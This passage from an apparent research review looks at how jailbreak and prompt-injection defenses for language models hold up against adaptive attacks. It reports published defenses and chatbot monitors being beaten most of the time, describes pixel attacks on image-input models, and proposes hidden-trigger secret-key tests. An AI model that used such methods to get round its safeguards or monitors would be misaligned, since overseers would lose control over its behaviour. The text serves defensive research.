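By 2020 nearly every paper on an image defense included an adaptive attack. Researchers who built defenses for language models mostly tested them on fixed lists of known malicious prompts, or with general automated attacks that used little compute and were not adapted to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues judged this testing worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

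"The Attacker Moves Second" (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a standard test to 96%. The attacks succeeded every time against circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations when it starts on a harmful answer.

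Gradient-based attacks had broken most image defenses, but they were the least reliable method against chatbot defenses. Reinforcement learning and searches guided by language models did better, and people did best. On a selected set of cases, the more than 500 participants in an online competition collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. Text has no equivalent of AutoAttack yet, so properly testing a chatbot defense takes far more resources than testing an image classifier.

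Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and tested only whether each defense could fail, so a defense that failed after thousands of tries may still stop casual misuse. They picked the 12 defenses to cover different techniques, so their result isn't a failure rate for all defenses. The result is still strong evidence against the original test results. It is less clear how far practice has changed since. Hu and colleagues, publishing four months later, counted the worst result over five attacks, which is stricter than reporting each one separately, but all five were general-purpose.

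*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different remedy eight months before the attack study. Like Rando and colleagues at about the same time, Schwinn and colleagues feared that the field would repeat the mistakes it had made with images. In image research, if an attack failed even when it could change the image without limit, that suggested the defense was masking gradients. Attacks on chatbots already have no such limit, and automated ones still often fail, so researchers can no longer use this sign to tell a strong defense from a weak attack.

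They therefore want some researchers to study problems with exact answers. For instance, a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists, and a program could check whether the key appears in the output. They also suggest testing one kind of harm at a time, using open models that don't change without notice, and building shared leaderboards.

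The main objection, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss, is that a simplified problem can miss what real attackers do. People experimenting with real chatbots found that simply rewording a request gets past many safeguards, which automated attacks had not revealed. The hidden-key test would therefore be useful for comparing attacks, but a poor basis for deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release. The researchers offer it as a complement to realistic tests, and it suits that role well.

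They doubted that outsiders would re-test many language-model defenses, because of the cost, and this has proved only partly right. Nasr and colleagues re-tested a dozen, but few university groups could match their team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Pixels as a way into a chatbot

The robustness problem in image classifiers carried over unchanged to language models that take images as input. Many of these models reuse an existing image network. *Robust CLIP* (2024) gives the examples of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which connect CLIP's image network, with its weights frozen, to a language model. The image network turns a picture into numbers, which the language model processes much as it does embedded words.

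Anyone who can shift those numbers with a small change to the pixels can therefore influence the output text. CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker can compute gradients instead of searching over words, the advantage Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

The remedy is also adversarial training, applied to the image network. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to give attacked ImageNet pictures the right label. That works for classification but can overfit to ImageNet's labels, and a chatbot needs much more information from a picture than a label. *Robust CLIP* introduced FARE, which uses no labels. The attack searches for the pixel change that moves the network's output furthest from the original CLIP's output for the clean picture, and FARE trains the network to bring its output back toward the original.

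The new image network's output stays close to the original's, so a developer can put the new network into LLaVA without retraining the language model. *Robust CLIP* trained versions at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and RobustBench also uses 4/255 for ImageNet. With the 4/255 version, LLaVA resisted the attack in the paper's demonstration and still described pictures well.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses better text descriptions to guide training. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (September 2026) examined models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Those that accept images were vulnerable to small pixel changes, and the altered images often worked on other models too, though this varied by dataset. Replacing the internal numbers with zeros hardly affected accuracy, so the models were probably not using them much. That the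 attacks barely changed these numbers is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

A robust image network protects only against small changes to pixels. It does not protect against a photograph of malicious instructions written on paper, because the network is supposed to read the text correctly.

### From unfamiliar images to harmful requests

OOD detectors and the monitors that companies put around chatbots are both meant to stop an input before the model's answer does harm. The developer of an OOD detector usually has no examples of what it must catch, while a chatbot monitor is normally a classifier trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. The most similar method in vision research is outlier exposure, which trains a detector on sample outliers.

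A chatbot's output is easier to monitor than an image classifier's. When a road-sign classifier outputs "stop", the label gives no hint that the input was a patch of noise, but a second model can read a chatbot's answer, which may be several paragraphs long, and judge whether it is dangerous. Schwinn and colleagues count this advantage among the new opportunities from language models, and cite strong results for classifiers that check both requests and answers.

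Developers can also monitor a model's activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) suggests using a probe, a small classifier applied to those activations, to detect when the disruption starts and stop the answer. Feature-based OOD scores such as the Mahalanobis distance are also computed from activations. Li and colleagues found that an image classifier's features often lack the information needed to recognize something new. A language model's features probably contain more of the information a monitor needs, because the model has learned from a huge range of text.

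Monitors are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors for malicious instructions and got past three more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Their automated attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which a company would normally hide. At least three of the four detectors were small classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about larger monitors that also read the model's answer. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection against unsophisticated attackers.

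False alarms matter more for chatbots than for image classifiers. Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the usual out-of-distribution (OOD) threshold, which rejects 5% of familiar inputs, a monitor would block 49,950 harmless requests to catch at most 1,000 harmful ones.

Monitors of this kind also don't address the original OOD question of whether an input resembles the model's training data. A request to interpret a rare type of medical scan is harmless, so a harm classifier will let it through whether or not the model was trained on such scans.

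### What stayed with images

Image researchers agreed on a fixed set of changes that an attacker could make, so their best results lasted. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 lost only three percentage points of its reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack in 2020. Nobody had defined which prompts latent adversarial training, a defense for language models, was supposed to stop. The best attack on Llama3-8B after this training succeeded 7% of the time in 2024 and 94% in 2026. The two tests used different requests and scoring rules, but most of the difference comes from a new kind of prompt that the first test did not include.

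Researchers can still measure attack success exactly for prompt injection, as they could with image classifiers, but jailbreaks need a judge to decide whether an attack worked. After reading samples, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the answers their automatic judge counted as successful attacks were failures. Such errors make a defense look worse than it is.

Most robustness certificates did not transfer to language models either. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to the size of the models and the complexity of language. Researchers generally have no proof that sets a lower limit on the robustness of a chatbot's free-form answers, so they can only test it with attacks. Attacks on text are weaker than attacks on images, so a low attack success rate can mean either that the defense is good or that nobody has yet tried hard enough to break it.
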